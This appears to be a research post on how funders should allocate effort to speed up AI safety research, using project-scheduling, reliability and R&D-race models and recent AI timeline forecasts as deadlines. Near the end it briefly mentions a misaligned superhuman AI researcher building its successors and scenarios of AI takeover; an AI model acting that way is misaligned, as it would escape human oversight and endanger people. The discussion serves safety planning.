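The 70% threshold was only an illustration, and a planner should compare tasks instead of using a fixed cut-off. If saving time took the same effort on every task, task 5 would be the better place to start, because it is almost always on the longest path.

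For larger networks, the planner needs to estimate a task's criticality index at every stage of a cut to its average duration. Wan and colleagues describe a method that Cho and Yum proposed in 2004. The planner simulates the project with several different average durations for the task, records the criticality index each time, and fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the results. The estimated gain is the area under the curve between the new average and the old one, which is the same integral as in the weakest-link case, applied to a whole network.

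Wan and colleagues found a way to get the curve with less computation. In each simulated run, they calculate how long the task would have to be to lie on the longest path. This threshold depends only on the other tasks, so the planner can reuse the same runs for every possible average length of the task.

### Funders who act separately

Speed-ups of necessary components are *complements*, since each makes the others more valuable, while speed-ups of rival approaches are *substitutes*, since each makes the others less valuable. If A, B and C are all necessary and a funder speeds up C by a year, B's chance of finishing last rises from 0.31 to 0.35. If they are rivals and a funder speeds up A by a year, B's chance of finishing first falls from 0.31 to 0.26.

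Müller and colleagues give the mathematical reason. When one option improves, the chance that any other option is the best falls or stays the same. The size of the effect depends on how likely that other option is to tie with the improved one for best. Two necessary components are therefore the strongest complements when they are likely to finish last at about the same time. They interact little if one is almost certain to finish years before the other.

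This creates a problem for funders who decide separately, even if they all want the same thing. Suppose there are two identical items, each with a Gumbel scale of 4 years, and two funders who can each take 4 years off one item. Each grant costs as much as 1.8 years of progress is worth.

If both items are necessary, the first grant gains 1.52 years and the second gains 2.48. Neither grant is worth making alone, but together they gain 4 years and cost the equivalent of 3.6, so each funder should go ahead only if the other will. If either item is enough, the first grant gains 2.48 years and the second only 1.52. One grant is clearly worth making, but two funders who don't know about each other may both make one, and the second costs more than it achieves. A funder who evaluates each grant as though nothing else will change undervalues it when both items are necessary and overvalues it when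 either is enough.

The problem is worse when each funder counts only its own benefits. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models two people whose efforts make a shared system more reliable. Under the weakest-link rule, each will match the other's effort up to some limit but won't do more than the other, so many levels of effort are stable, including none. Under the best-shot rule, the person with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work.

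Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, add that under the weakest-link rule, everybody is better off in stable outcomes with higher effort. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the one with the highest effort, but Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported this.

One remedy is for somebody to commit first. In Varian's model, if one person moves first under the weakest-link rule, the other matches the effort and they reach the best of the stable outcomes. A funder of one necessary component might therefore announce its grant early, so that other funders know their own grants won't be wasted. Under the best-shot rule, moving first can make things worse, because the first person may do nothing and leave all the work to somebody who cares less about the result. Payments between funders may help here, since Cornes and Hartley find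 that, in some best-shot games, a transfer can settle who contributes and leave everybody better off.

Governments could face the same choices. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) asks whether the idea of a public good helps address the challenges of advanced AI. If it does, countries funding different necessary components would need assurances that the others will fund theirs, while countries funding rival approaches would mainly need to know which ones others already fund.

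### When each further month costs more

The case for backing a single approach depends on the second year of speed-up costing no more than the first, but in research it probably costs more. The first extra researchers can take on the most useful neglected work, while later ones may have to wait for equipment or for one another's results. Some steps, such as training runs, may also take a minimum amount of time regardless of funding.

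Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the pace of AI capability research as proportional to the square root of the computing power devoted to it. Halving the computing power therefore slows research by only 29%, and doubling the pace requires four times as much computing power. This relationship is assumed, not measured, and it concerns capability research rather than safety research, but it shows how strongly returns to effort might diminish.

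Suppose speed-ups follow the same pattern, so four times the effort saves twice as much time. Take the three identical rival approaches again, with enough effort to speed up one of them by two years. Concentrating all the effort on one approach still gains 0.78 years. But a third of the effort now saves 1.15 years instead of 0.67, so an even split brings all three approaches forward by 1.15 years, for a gain of 1.15 years. Spreading the effort is now much better, even though any one approach would be enough.

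The even split would also be better under much weaker diminishing returns. In this example, it beats putting all the effort into one approach whenever doubling the effort raises the time saved by less than about 80%. This threshold falls as the budget grows, because the advantage of concentrating increases with the time saved. With enough effort to save eight years on one approach, the even split is better only if doubling the effort raises the time saved by less than about 43%.

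In the best-shot case, convexity is a weak argument for concentrating a modest budget, and a funder should first find out how quickly each approach runs out of useful work to fund. In the weakest-link case, diminishing returns already favor spreading the budget, and rising costs strengthen that argument.

### When effort raises the rate of success

The calculations so far assume that a speed-up takes the same amount of time off an arrival date whether that date is early or late. This seems right for removing a known delay, such as a three-month wait for access to a model. It is less plausible for a search in which nobody knows which attempt will succeed. Doubling the number of attempts saves little time if success was coming next month anyway, but many years if it was decades away.

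A simple model of such a search gives each approach a constant *rate of success*, the chance per year that it succeeds now if it hasn't yet. The arrival time then has an exponential distribution, and its average is 1 divided by the rate. If several approaches are running independently and any one is enough, their rates add up:

expected time to first success = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Here λᵢ is the rate of approach i. Only the sum of the rates matters, so adding a given amount to any of them has the same effect.

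Suppose two approaches have success rates of 1/4 and 1/8 per year, so they take 4 and 8 years on average. The first success comes after 2.67 years on average, and adding 1/8 to either rate reduces this to 2 years. The faster approach is twice as likely to succeed first, but this advantage is offset because the addition shortens its average time by only a third, from 4 years to 2.67, while it halves the slower one's, from 8 years to 4.

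The increasing returns disappear as well. The first addition of 1/8 brings the expected first success forward by 0.67 years, but the second brings it forward by only 0.4, from 2 years to 1.6. A funder in this situation should buy the cheapest increase in the total rate, whichever approach it comes from. If each approach becomes harder to improve as more people join it, the funder should spread the money so that one more dollar would raise any approach's rate by the same amount.

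When both items are necessary, the expected finish still depends heavily on which one gets the help. With rates of 1/4 and 1/8 per year, the expected finish is 9.33 years away. Adding 1/8 to the slower rate cuts this to 6 years, while adding it to the faster one cuts it only to 8.67. The case for levelling the rates therefore still holds under the changed model, but the case for favouring the leading approach does not.

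Multiplying the average time saved by the bottleneck probability also no longer gives the expected gain. Raising a constant rate shortens an item's arrival time by the same percentage in every outcome, so it saves the most time when the item is slow, which is also when a necessary component tends to come last. With three identical necessary components, cutting the average time of one by a month gains 0.61 months, although its chance of being last is only a third. With three identical rival approaches, the same cut gains only 0.11 months, because an approach that comes first has usually been quick and has little time left to save.

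This probably explains some of the errors that Wan and colleagues found in Cho and Yum's method, which assumes that speeding up a task shifts the whole distribution of its duration. They compared the method with direct simulation on projects of 60 tasks, cutting the average duration of one likely bottleneck by 10%. When durations were normally distributed, the cut shifted the whole distribution, and both methods gave a gain of about 2.2 time units. When durations were exponentially distributed, the cut was proportional, and Cho and Yum's method gave a gain of 1.3, compared with 2.6 from direct simulation.

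Adding up the rates also assumes that the searches do not help one another. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out. The agents in a team had to choose different approaches, but they could read one another's results and switch to an approach that was clearly doing better. Teams of three solved as many games as 13 agents working alone, and teams of five solved as many as 33.

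Teams did worse than independent agents when each agent had little computing power. Teams of two also had no advantage on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computing tasks where an agent may not be able to tell which of two partial solutions is better. If research teams behave similarly, funding several rival approaches is worth more when the teams share their results as they go and can reliably judge them.

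## How the spread of arrival times changes the answer

The examples with components A, B and C gave every date the same uncertainty, a Gumbel scale of 4 years. A funder who knew the dates better, or knew some better than others, might choose a different component to speed up.

### When all the dates are equally uncertain

Suppose again that A, B and C are all necessary and have typical arrival dates 6, 8 and 10 years away. A funder has two years of speed-up to allocate. The table gives the average gain, in years, for three levels of uncertainty.

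| Scale | Chances that A, B and C are last | Both years on C | Both years on B | Both years on A | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 1.38 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 2 years | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.09 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| 4 years | 0.19, 0.31, 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

An even split gains eight months however uncertain the dates are. Putting both years on C gains more, but its advantage over an even split falls from 0.72 years at a scale of 1 to 0.22 years at a scale of 4. Working out which component is slowest is therefore less valuable when the dates are more uncertain.

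Picking the wrong component also does less harm when the dates are very uncertain, but the possible loss shrinks more slowly than the possible gain. Suppose a funder who fails to pick C is equally likely to pick A or B. At a scale of 1, funding only one component beats an even split if the funder picks C more than 46% of the time. At a scale of 4, the threshold rises to 54%.

Choosing the wrong approach to speed up matters less if any one of the three is enough. With the mirror-image distribution and a scale of 4, saving two years on A, the fastest approach, gains 1.14 years. Saving two years on B gains 0.73 years, which is still more than splitting the two years evenly would gain, because time saved on a single approach has increasing returns.

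### When one date is far more uncertain than the rest

Now suppose that safety needs eleven components, each with an average arrival date of year 10. The dates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 year for ten of the components and 5 years for the eleventh. The eleventh has a 0.38 chance of arriving last, and each of the others has a chance of about 0.06. A month saved on the eleventh is therefore worth about six times as much as a month saved on any other, even though their average dates are the same.

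The latest of the ten ordinary components arrives around year 11.5 on average. The eleventh has a 38% chance of arriving later than that, compared with 6% for any particular ordinary component. The eleventh is just as likely to be very early as very late, so if the eleven items were rival approaches, it would have a 38% chance of coming first.

Evans, Rivest and Stark (2014) proved a general version of this in *Leading the Field*. If three or more independent quantities vary symmetrically around the same average, the most variable one is the most likely to be the highest and also the most likely to be the lowest. One of their examples is that the schools with the best average test scores are often small, because an average over few pupils can easily end up far above or below the others. With only two schools the effect disappears, since each has an even chance of beating the other.

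For three normally distributed dates with the same average and standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃, they give the exact probability:

P(item 1 is last) = arccos(−σ₁² / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)(σ₁² + σ₃²))) / 2π

With standard deviations of 4, 2 and 1 years, the chances of being last are 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27.

A component with a very predictable date is almost never the bottleneck in a large group. If the eleventh component were certain to arrive in year 10, it would come last only if the other ten all arrived before then, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Widening its spread can raise that chance, but never above one half, because the component becomes just as likely to arrive extremely early as extremely late.

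An uncertain component can be the best one to speed up even if it arrives earlier than the others on average. If the eleventh component had an average arrival date of year 8 instead of year 10, it would still have a 0.24 chance of arriving last, about three times the chance of any other component.

### When the dates are skewed

Average dates can mislead more when the uncertainty is lopsided. Suppose component A will certainly take 10 years, while B has a 60% chance of taking 11 years and a 40% chance of taking 3. B finishes last 60% of the time, even though it takes only 7.8 years on average. If both are necessary, speeding up B by a month brings completion forward by 0.6 months on average, compared with 0.4 months for A.

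B's average is low only because B might take three years, which doesn't reduce the risk that it takes eleven. If either item is enough, A is more likely to come first, so a month saved on A gains 0.6 months and a month saved on B gains 0.4. A funder who went by the averages would choose the wrong item whether both items are needed or either is enough.

This applies only to small speed-ups. If both components are necessary, speeding up B by more than a year has no further benefit, because B then never arrives after A. The expected gain is 0.6 years from speeding up B by two years, 0.8 years from speeding up A by two years, and one year from speeding up each by one year.

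In real projects, the long tail is usually on the late side. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, report that a lognormal distribution was plausible in every set of project data tested, sometimes after a correction for people who finish early but report finishing on time. The standard deviation was typically about as large as the average, and in some cases more than twice as large. A lognormal task with an average and a standard deviation of 10 years has an even chance of finishing within 7.1 years. It has only about a one-in-three chance of taking more than 10 years, but when it does, it often takes much longer.

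There is less evidence about research. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, looked up when mathematicians had stated 144 conjectures and when they had settled 60 of them; the other 84 were still open. Hisano and Sornette could not reject the simplest model, in which each conjecture has a constant 1% chance per year of being settled and so takes 100 years on average. But three other distributions, including the lognormal, fitted about as well. Their list probably left out many problems that took only a few years, and the number of mathematicians had grown greatly over the period. The data also end in January 2012, so the 100-year average is weak evidence about mathematics done with modern AI.

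A long late tail does not necessarily make a component more likely to arrive last. Suppose the eleventh component's arrival date is lognormal instead of normal, with the same average of 10 years and standard deviation of 5. Its chance of being last falls from 0.38 to 0.30, and its chance of being first rises to 0.45. Because the average is unchanged, many moderately early outcomes have to balance a few very late ones, and the component now has an even chance of arriving before year 9. A funder estimating a bottleneck probability needs to consider how often a component will arrive later than the others, not how late it might be.

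### When the components share a delay

If every component arrives three years later than expected, the same one still comes last. Let D be a *common delay*, a source of uncertainty that moves all the dates together, and let Xᵢ be the rest of component i's arrival time. Then

max(D + X₁, …, D + Xₙ) = D + max(X₁, …, Xₙ)

The delay changes the finish date but does not affect the comparison between components, however uncertain the delay is. The same is true of the earliest date in the best-shot case.

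Suppose two funders agree that the dates of A, B and C each have a standard deviation of 5.1 years. The first thinks the errors are independent, which gives C a 0.51 chance of being last. The second thinks most of the uncertainty comes from a delay shared by all three, with a standard deviation of 5 years, and that each also has its own error with a Gumbel scale of 1 year. This gives C a 0.87 chance of being last. Although both funders are equally unsure when C will arrive, the first expects that speeding up C by two years would bring the completion of all three forward by 0.89 years, while the second expects 1.38 years.

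Spreading effort across components therefore has to be justified by uncertainty about the order in which they will be finished, such as whether exploration guarantees will take longer than a good debate format. Uncertainty about how hard AI safety is as a whole does not justify it.

Shared delays may also be proportional. Trietsch and Baker multiply every task's duration in a project by the same random factor, to allow for projects that are slow throughout. They tested the usual assumption that task durations are independent on five projects, by calculating how likely each project would be, under that assumption, to finish at least as quickly as it did. For three of the five, the probability was below 1% or above 99%, which would be very unlikely if the durations were independent.

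Multiplying all the dates by the same factor doesn't change their order, so the expected gain from a small speed-up is still the same share of the time taken off the component. But a factor above one widens the gaps between dates, which matters for larger speed-ups. If two necessary components are due in years 9 and 10, taking two years off the slower one brings completion forward by only one year. If everything takes twice as long, they are due in years 18 and 20, and taking two years off the slower one brings completion forward by the full two years.

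Many causes of delay affect some components but not others. A shortage of computing power that delayed B and C but not A would make A less likely to be last. The US Government Accountability Office describes a way to include such causes in a simulation. The planner lists the main risks and assigns each one to all the tasks it would affect. In each simulated run, a risk affects either all of its tasks or none of them, so the planner doesn't have to guess a correlation for every pair of tasks.

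### How uncertainty moves the finish date

Uncertainty also changes how long the whole portfolio takes. Suppose two items have independent, normally distributed arrival dates, each with an average of year 10 and a standard deviation of 3 years. The portfolio is finished in year 11.7 on average if both items are necessary, and in year 8.3 if either is enough.

Schedulers call the delay in the weakest-link case "merge bias", the same effect that made PERT's estimates too optimistic. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes a Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery had to wait for all 57 tasks leading into it. If each task had an independent 99% chance of finishing on time, the delivery would have only a 56% chance of being on time.

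Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, published formulas for the later of two normally distributed dates. *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* and a more recent paper, *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026), both restate them. Let μ₁ be the later of the two averages and μ₂ the earlier, σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations, and ρ the correlation. Then

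a = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

k = (μ₁ − μ₂) / a

expected date of the later item = μ₁ + a × [φ(k) − k × Φ(−k)]

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, Φ is the probability to the left of that point, and a is the standard deviation of the gap between the two dates. The expected date of the earlier item is μ₂ minus the same correction.

In the example, a is 4.2 years, k is 0 and the correction is 1.7 years. If one item had an average date of year 4 instead of year 10, the correction would be only about 0.15 years, because that item would rarely be the later one. A correlation of 0.5 between the two dates reduces the correction from 1.7 years to 1.2. If the two dates always shift by the same amount, the correction is zero.

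Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to calculate the answer for any number of equally correlated dates from the answer for independent ones. If the dates have a positive correlation ρ, the expected delay between their common average date and the last arrival is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For ten necessary components with independent errors and a standard deviation of 5 years, the last one arrives on average 7.7 years after the common average date. With a correlation of 0.8, it arrives on average 3.4 years after that date.

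Correlation therefore helps when every component is necessary. It hurts when the items are alternatives and only the best result counts, because a project whose results mirror those of an existing project then adds nothing. Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002) make this second point about companies looking for cheaper ways to make a product, in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*.

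#### When to reduce risk and when to seek it

Making one necessary component more predictable can be worth as much as making it faster. In the two-component example, reducing one component's standard deviation from 3 years to 2 brings the expected finish forward by about three months, even though that component's average date stays the same. Speeding the component up by half a year would gain slightly less. A team might make a component more predictable by choosing a familiar method over a novel one, or by preparing a backup in case the main method runs late.

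A better forecast reduces the funder's uncertainty, but by itself it doesn't change when the components arrive. The finish date moves only if somebody acts on the forecast, for example by sending help to the component that now looks slowest.

If either item is enough, a riskier approach may be better. Suppose a funder already supports one approach with an average success date of year 10 and a standard deviation of 3 years, and is choosing a second. Adding a similar approach brings the expected first success to year 8.3, while adding one with an average of year 12 and a standard deviation of 6 years brings it to year 8.2. The riskier approach is two years slower on average but slightly more useful, because it is more likely to succeed very early, and the existing approach limits the delay if it is late.

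This advantage depends on being able to use an early success. Suppose the two approaches are alternative ways to obtain one component, and another necessary component will not arrive until year 10. A success in year 4 is then no better than a success in year 10, so the funder should care only about the risk that the first component arrives after year 10.

### Why competing researchers choose a different amount of risk

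Researchers who compete to be first may not choose the amount of risk that is best for society. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two teams working on the same problem. Each team's result has a score, which can represent its quality or how quickly the team gets it. Society benefits only from the result with the higher score, and the team that produced it gets the whole reward.

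In their example, one team's score is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 5. The other team can choose a project with the same range, or a riskier one that ranges from 3 to 6 with the same average. Choosing the riskier project raises the expected value of the better result by 0.22, but it raises that team's expected reward by 0.28, and the extra 0.06 comes from its rival's expected reward. If the riskier project cost an extra 0.25, the team would choose it even though society would be better off if it didn't.

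The result depends on the shape of the distribution. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that competition leads to too much risk if 1 + x × f′(x)/f(x) is positive, where f is the probability density of the score x. This condition requires that high scores not become rare too quickly. Klette and de Meza (1986), in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?*, similarly found that for symmetric invention times, competing firms never take less risk than is best for society and may take more.

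Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that the difference between the private and social optimum depends on how skewed the discovery dates are and how much the competitors dislike risk. An example with scores shows how skew can reverse the bias. Suppose the rival scores 4 with probability 0.8 and 9 with probability 0.2. The other team can score 5 for certain, or take an even chance of 3 or 7. The gamble raises the expected value of the better result from 5.8 to 6.2, so society would prefer it. But the team will play safe, because a certain 5 beats the rival most of the time and the gamble would cut the team's expected reward from 4.0 to 2.8.

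Researchers may also avoid risk because they need to show results. Bardsley (1999), in *The optimal management of research portfolios*, argues that managers should partly accommodate this caution. If a project has only a 10% chance of success, a manager learns almost nothing from its failure about whether the scientist worked hard, so effort is difficult to reward. He concludes that a manager who looks only at expected benefits will choose projects that are too risky, and that each laboratory should have a mixture of projects.

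Bhattacharya and Mookherjee found that neither firms nor society has any preference for correlated projects as such. Dasgupta and Maskin also assume that unusual projects cost more, and find that competing teams then choose projects that are too similar. A team that tries something different raises the chance that one team succeeds when the other fails. Society gets the full benefit, but part of it goes to the rival, so each team has too little reason to pay the extra cost.

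Competition can also make research too fast. In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) models a patent race in which each firm can choose any distribution of discovery dates, with earlier dates costing more. The firms' breakthroughs tend to come earlier than they would if a planner chose one distribution for all of them, because the winner gets the whole prize while society gains only the time until a rival would have made the same discovery.

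All of these models concern rivals in the best-shot case. The mismatch may be worse if the teams are competing to produce one of several necessary components, because the first team to publish still gets the credit, but society may have to wait years for the other components before it can use the result.

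## When results must arrive before a deadline

Suppose a developer will release a powerful system in year 9 whether or not the safety research is complete. A funder then wants to raise the chance that all the necessary research is done by then. The speed-up that raises this chance most may not be the one that most reduces the expected time to finish.

Let D be the deadline. For each item i, the funder needs to know Fᵢ(D), the chance that it arrives by the deadline, and fᵢ(D), the probability density of its arrival time at the deadline. If fᵢ(D) is 12% per year, the item has about a 1% chance of arriving in the month after the deadline, so speeding it up by a month raises its chance of being on time by about one percentage point.

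If every component is necessary and the arrival times are independent, the separate chances multiply:

P(all ready by D) = F₁(D) × F₂(D) × … × Fₙ(D)

Saving a short time d on component i then adds about

d × fᵢ(D) × (the product of the other components' Fⱼ(D))

The speed-up makes a difference only if component i would have just missed the deadline and all the others are on time. For rival approaches, it makes a difference only if approach i would have just missed the deadline and all the others are late, so it adds about

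d × fᵢ(D) × (the product of the other approaches' 1 − Fⱼ(D))

Engineers use almost the same calculation to decide which part of a machine to improve. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) describes a measure that Birnbaum introduced in 1969, the rate at which a system's reliability rises as one part becomes more reliable. In the paper's example, three parts work with probabilities 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. Improving the least reliable part helps most if the system needs all three, but improving the most reliable part helps most if any one is enough. Birnbaum's measure gives the value of one percentage point of a part's reliability. A funder choosing which research to speed up also needs to know how many percentage points a one-month speedup would add, which is why fᵢ(D) appears in the formulas.

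### Two necessary components and three deadlines

Suppose components A and B are both necessary. On average, A arrives in year 10 and B in year 8. The two dates are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. The gains in the table are in percentage points.

| Deadline | Chance that both are ready | Gain from a month saved on A | Gain from a month saved on B | A's share of the two gains |
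|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | 0.4% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 61% |
| Year 9 | 21% | 1.0 | 0.45 | 69% |
| Year 12 | 82% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 84% |

A is the better choice at every deadline considered, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the deadline. A month saved on A adds about 28 times as much with a deadline in year 9 as with one in year 6.

A has a 76% chance of arriving last, so it would get 76% of the value if the funder cared only about the expected finish date. With a deadline in year 12, A's share is higher because B is almost certain to be ready by then and nearly all the remaining risk comes from A. An early deadline makes the shares more equal because B is likely to be late too. With a deadline in year 6, saving a month on A raises its chance of being ready by about a tenth, from 2.3% to 2.5%, and saving a month on B raises its chance by about a fifteenth, from 15.9% to 16.9%. The funder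 should compare these proportional increases because the chance that both are ready is the product of the two chances. The increases become more alike as the deadline gets earlier, and with a deadline in year 2, A's share would be only 56%.

If A and B were rival approaches, the faster one would matter more, but their shares of the value would be closer with a later deadline. B would get 84% of the value with a deadline in year 6 and 61% with a deadline in year 12.

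Postponing the deadline by a month has the same effect as saving a month on every item, so the postponement is worth the sum of the separate gains. For a deadline in year 9, that sum is about 1.5 percentage points.

A delay shared by all components doesn't change how much speeding up one of them moves the expected finish date, but it matters when there is a fixed deadline. If the components' dates depend on one another, the funder has to replace the product in the formula with the chance that the other components are on time given that component i arrives at the deadline. Suppose the dates of A and B have a correlation of 0.5. If A is ready as early as year 6, research in general has probably gone well, and B has an even chance of being ready too. With a deadline in year 6, saving a month on A then adds 0.11 percentage points to the chance of finishing on time, compared with 0.04 if the dates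 were independent.

### When the deadline is uncertain too

Funders rarely know the deadline. If it is equally likely to fall in any month of the period when the work might finish, the earlier rule comes back:

gain in the chance of success ≈ (chance that the deadline falls in a given month) × (months saved) × (bottleneck probability)

To see why, take the weakest-link case. For each possible deadline, the gain depends on the chance that component i arrives just after it, when all the others have already arrived. Adding up these chances over all possible deadlines counts each way component i could arrive last once, so the total is its bottleneck probability. The same argument works for rival approaches, with "first" in place of "last".

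In the example, A and B will almost certainly both become ready between year 5 and year 15. If the deadline is equally likely to fall in any of those 120 months, each month has a 0.83% chance. Saving a month on A adds 0.83% × 0.76, or about 0.63 percentage points, to the chance that both are ready in time, and saving a month on B adds about 0.20.

Reliability theory went through the same step. Szajowski and Średnicka explain that Birnbaum's measure applies at one fixed time, and that Barlow and Proschan removed this limit in 1975 by adding up over all times. Their measure is the probability that a particular part causes the system to fail, and these probabilities sum to one across the parts. A machine that can run on any one of its parts fails when the last part does, so it corresponds to the weakest-link case here. Barlow and Proschan assumed that parts fail independently. *On the extensions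 of Barlow-Proschan importance index and system signature* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2011) gives a formula for parts whose lifetimes depend on one another, assuming only that no two fail at the same moment. The rule for an evenly spread deadline also holds when the dates depend on one another, since we can include that dependence when we calculate a bottleneck probability.

The rule fails if some deadlines are much more likely than others within the period that matters. Suppose that each month, if the deadline hasn't arrived yet, it has the same chance of arriving, and the average wait is two years. Early deadlines then get more weight, and A's share of the value falls from 76% to 70%. The rule fails more badly if the deadline will probably come before any of the work is ready, or long after all of it is.

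It also fails if meeting an early deadline is worth more or less than meeting a late one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI systems fully automate AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. The research group estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a small group is less likely to seize extreme power. It also thinks that people who can start work now can probably reduce takeover risk more in the 2027 scenario, by enough to outweigh this difference. It leans towards 2035 for funders, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. Forethought calls these rough estimates, but a funder who accepts something like them should weight each possible deadline by the value of meeting it as well as by its probability.

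### Concentrating or levelling with a deadline

With rival approaches, the choice between concentrating and spreading depends on the *hazard rate*. This is the rate of success from the earlier model of a search, except that it can now change over time:

hazard rate at time t = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

The funder misses the deadline only if every approach fails to deliver in time. If the approaches are independent, the chance of this is e^(−H), where H is the sum of all the approaches' hazard rates accumulated until the deadline. Speeding up an approach by a year adds one more year of its hazard rate to H, because another year of its progress happens before the deadline.

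If hazard rates rise as progress accumulates, the second year saved on an approach adds more than the first, and the funder should concentrate on one approach. Suppose two approaches each succeed in year 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and the deadline is year 8. The chance that at least one succeeds in time is 29%. Saving two years on one approach raises it to 58%, while saving one year on each raises it to 52%.

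If hazard rates fall over time, perhaps because each failure adds to the doubt that the approach can work at all, the funder should spread the effort. Suppose each approach has a hazard rate of 1/(10 + t) after t years, which falls from 10% a year initially to 5% in year 10. With a deadline in year 5 and four years of speed-up to allocate, an even split gives a 65.4% chance of success and concentrating gives 64.9%. The difference is small and disappears if hazard rates are constant.

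This seems to contradict the earlier result that, if each month of speed-up takes the same resources, backing a single approach is always at least as good for the expected finish date. The two differ because the earlier result let a speed-up move an early success to a date before today, which is impossible. When the hazard rate is highest at the start, early successes are common, and counting these impossible gains makes backing a single approach look better.

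Levelling works best for necessary components when the logarithm of F is concave, which means that each further year saved on a component multiplies its chance of being on time by a smaller factor. For a deadline of year 6, the first year saved on A multiplies its chance by 2.9, the second by 2.4 and the third by 1.9. A funder with four years to allot should therefore spend three on A and one on B, which brings both average dates to year 7 and gives a 9.5% chance that both are ready by year 6. Splitting the years evenly or spending all four on A gives 7.9%. If the components have different spreads, the funder should equalise f(D)/F(D) rather than the average dates.

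Most standard distributions meet this condition. *Log-concave Probability and its Applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004) proves that if the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for the normal distribution, then the logarithm of F is concave and the hazard rate rises. A decreasing density also makes the logarithm of F concave, but doesn't guarantee a rising hazard rate.

The logarithm of F can therefore be concave even when the hazard rate does not always rise. *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024) gives the lognormal and Pareto distributions as examples. Project durations are often roughly lognormal. For a lognormal date with a mean and standard deviation of 10 years, the hazard rate climbs to about 14% a year near year 7 and then slowly declines. A funder should level necessary components of this kind whatever the deadline, but should concentrate on one rival approach only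 if the deadline is fairly close.

#### When one speed-up alone gains nothing

A funder can use levelling to divide a budget, but the budget may be too small to do any good. Suppose two necessary components are both certain to arrive in month 30 and the deadline is month 24. Saving six months on only one of them gains nothing because the other is still late, but saving six months on both guarantees that the deadline is met.

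Much the same happens when the components are very likely, but not certain, to be late. Suppose each of two components has an average finish date of year 10, with a standard deviation of 1 year, and the deadline is year 6. The chance that both are on time is about one in a billion. Saving four years on one component raises it to about 1 in 63,000, and saving four years on both raises it to 1 in 4. The first months saved on a necessary component are always the most valuable when the measure is the expected finish date, but with a deadline, the first few years saved may be almost worthless unless somebody funds the rest of the speedup needed to meet it.

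### Current forecasts as deadlines

AI safety has no agreed deadline, but one candidate is the date when AI systems take over AI research, since AI might then improve too quickly for human safety researchers to keep up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts of this date. It counts AI as a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the team member with the shortest forecast had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

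Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. They base this mainly on an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent AI safety research organisation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores on a composite of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. They treat its arrival much like a deadline because they think companies are not on track to align such a system, and that letting a misaligned one build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position.

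Other forecasters expect it somewhat later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also separates several milestones that people often confuse, including when AI research is automated, when a takeover becomes visible, and a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The last of these is the closest to a deadline in the sense used here. It might come well after AI research is automated, in which case a safety result could still be useful in between.

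The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked panelists when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it did, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median of 2047. The panel answered before METR's report, and the question set a high bar for AGI. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) also found that experts and superforecasters had predicted too little progress over the previous 18 months, which is a reason to give these late dates less weight.

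The experts' forecast is close to the evenly spread deadline described above, with a probability of roughly 2% a year from now until 2065. After allowing for the 20% chance that the deadline does not arrive this century, the probability is about 0.13% a month, so saving a month on component A would add about 0.1 percentage points. The AI Futures Project's forecast puts more than half the probability on a single year, so a funder who accepts it should use the formulas for a fixed deadline.

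#### What a deadline one to three years away does

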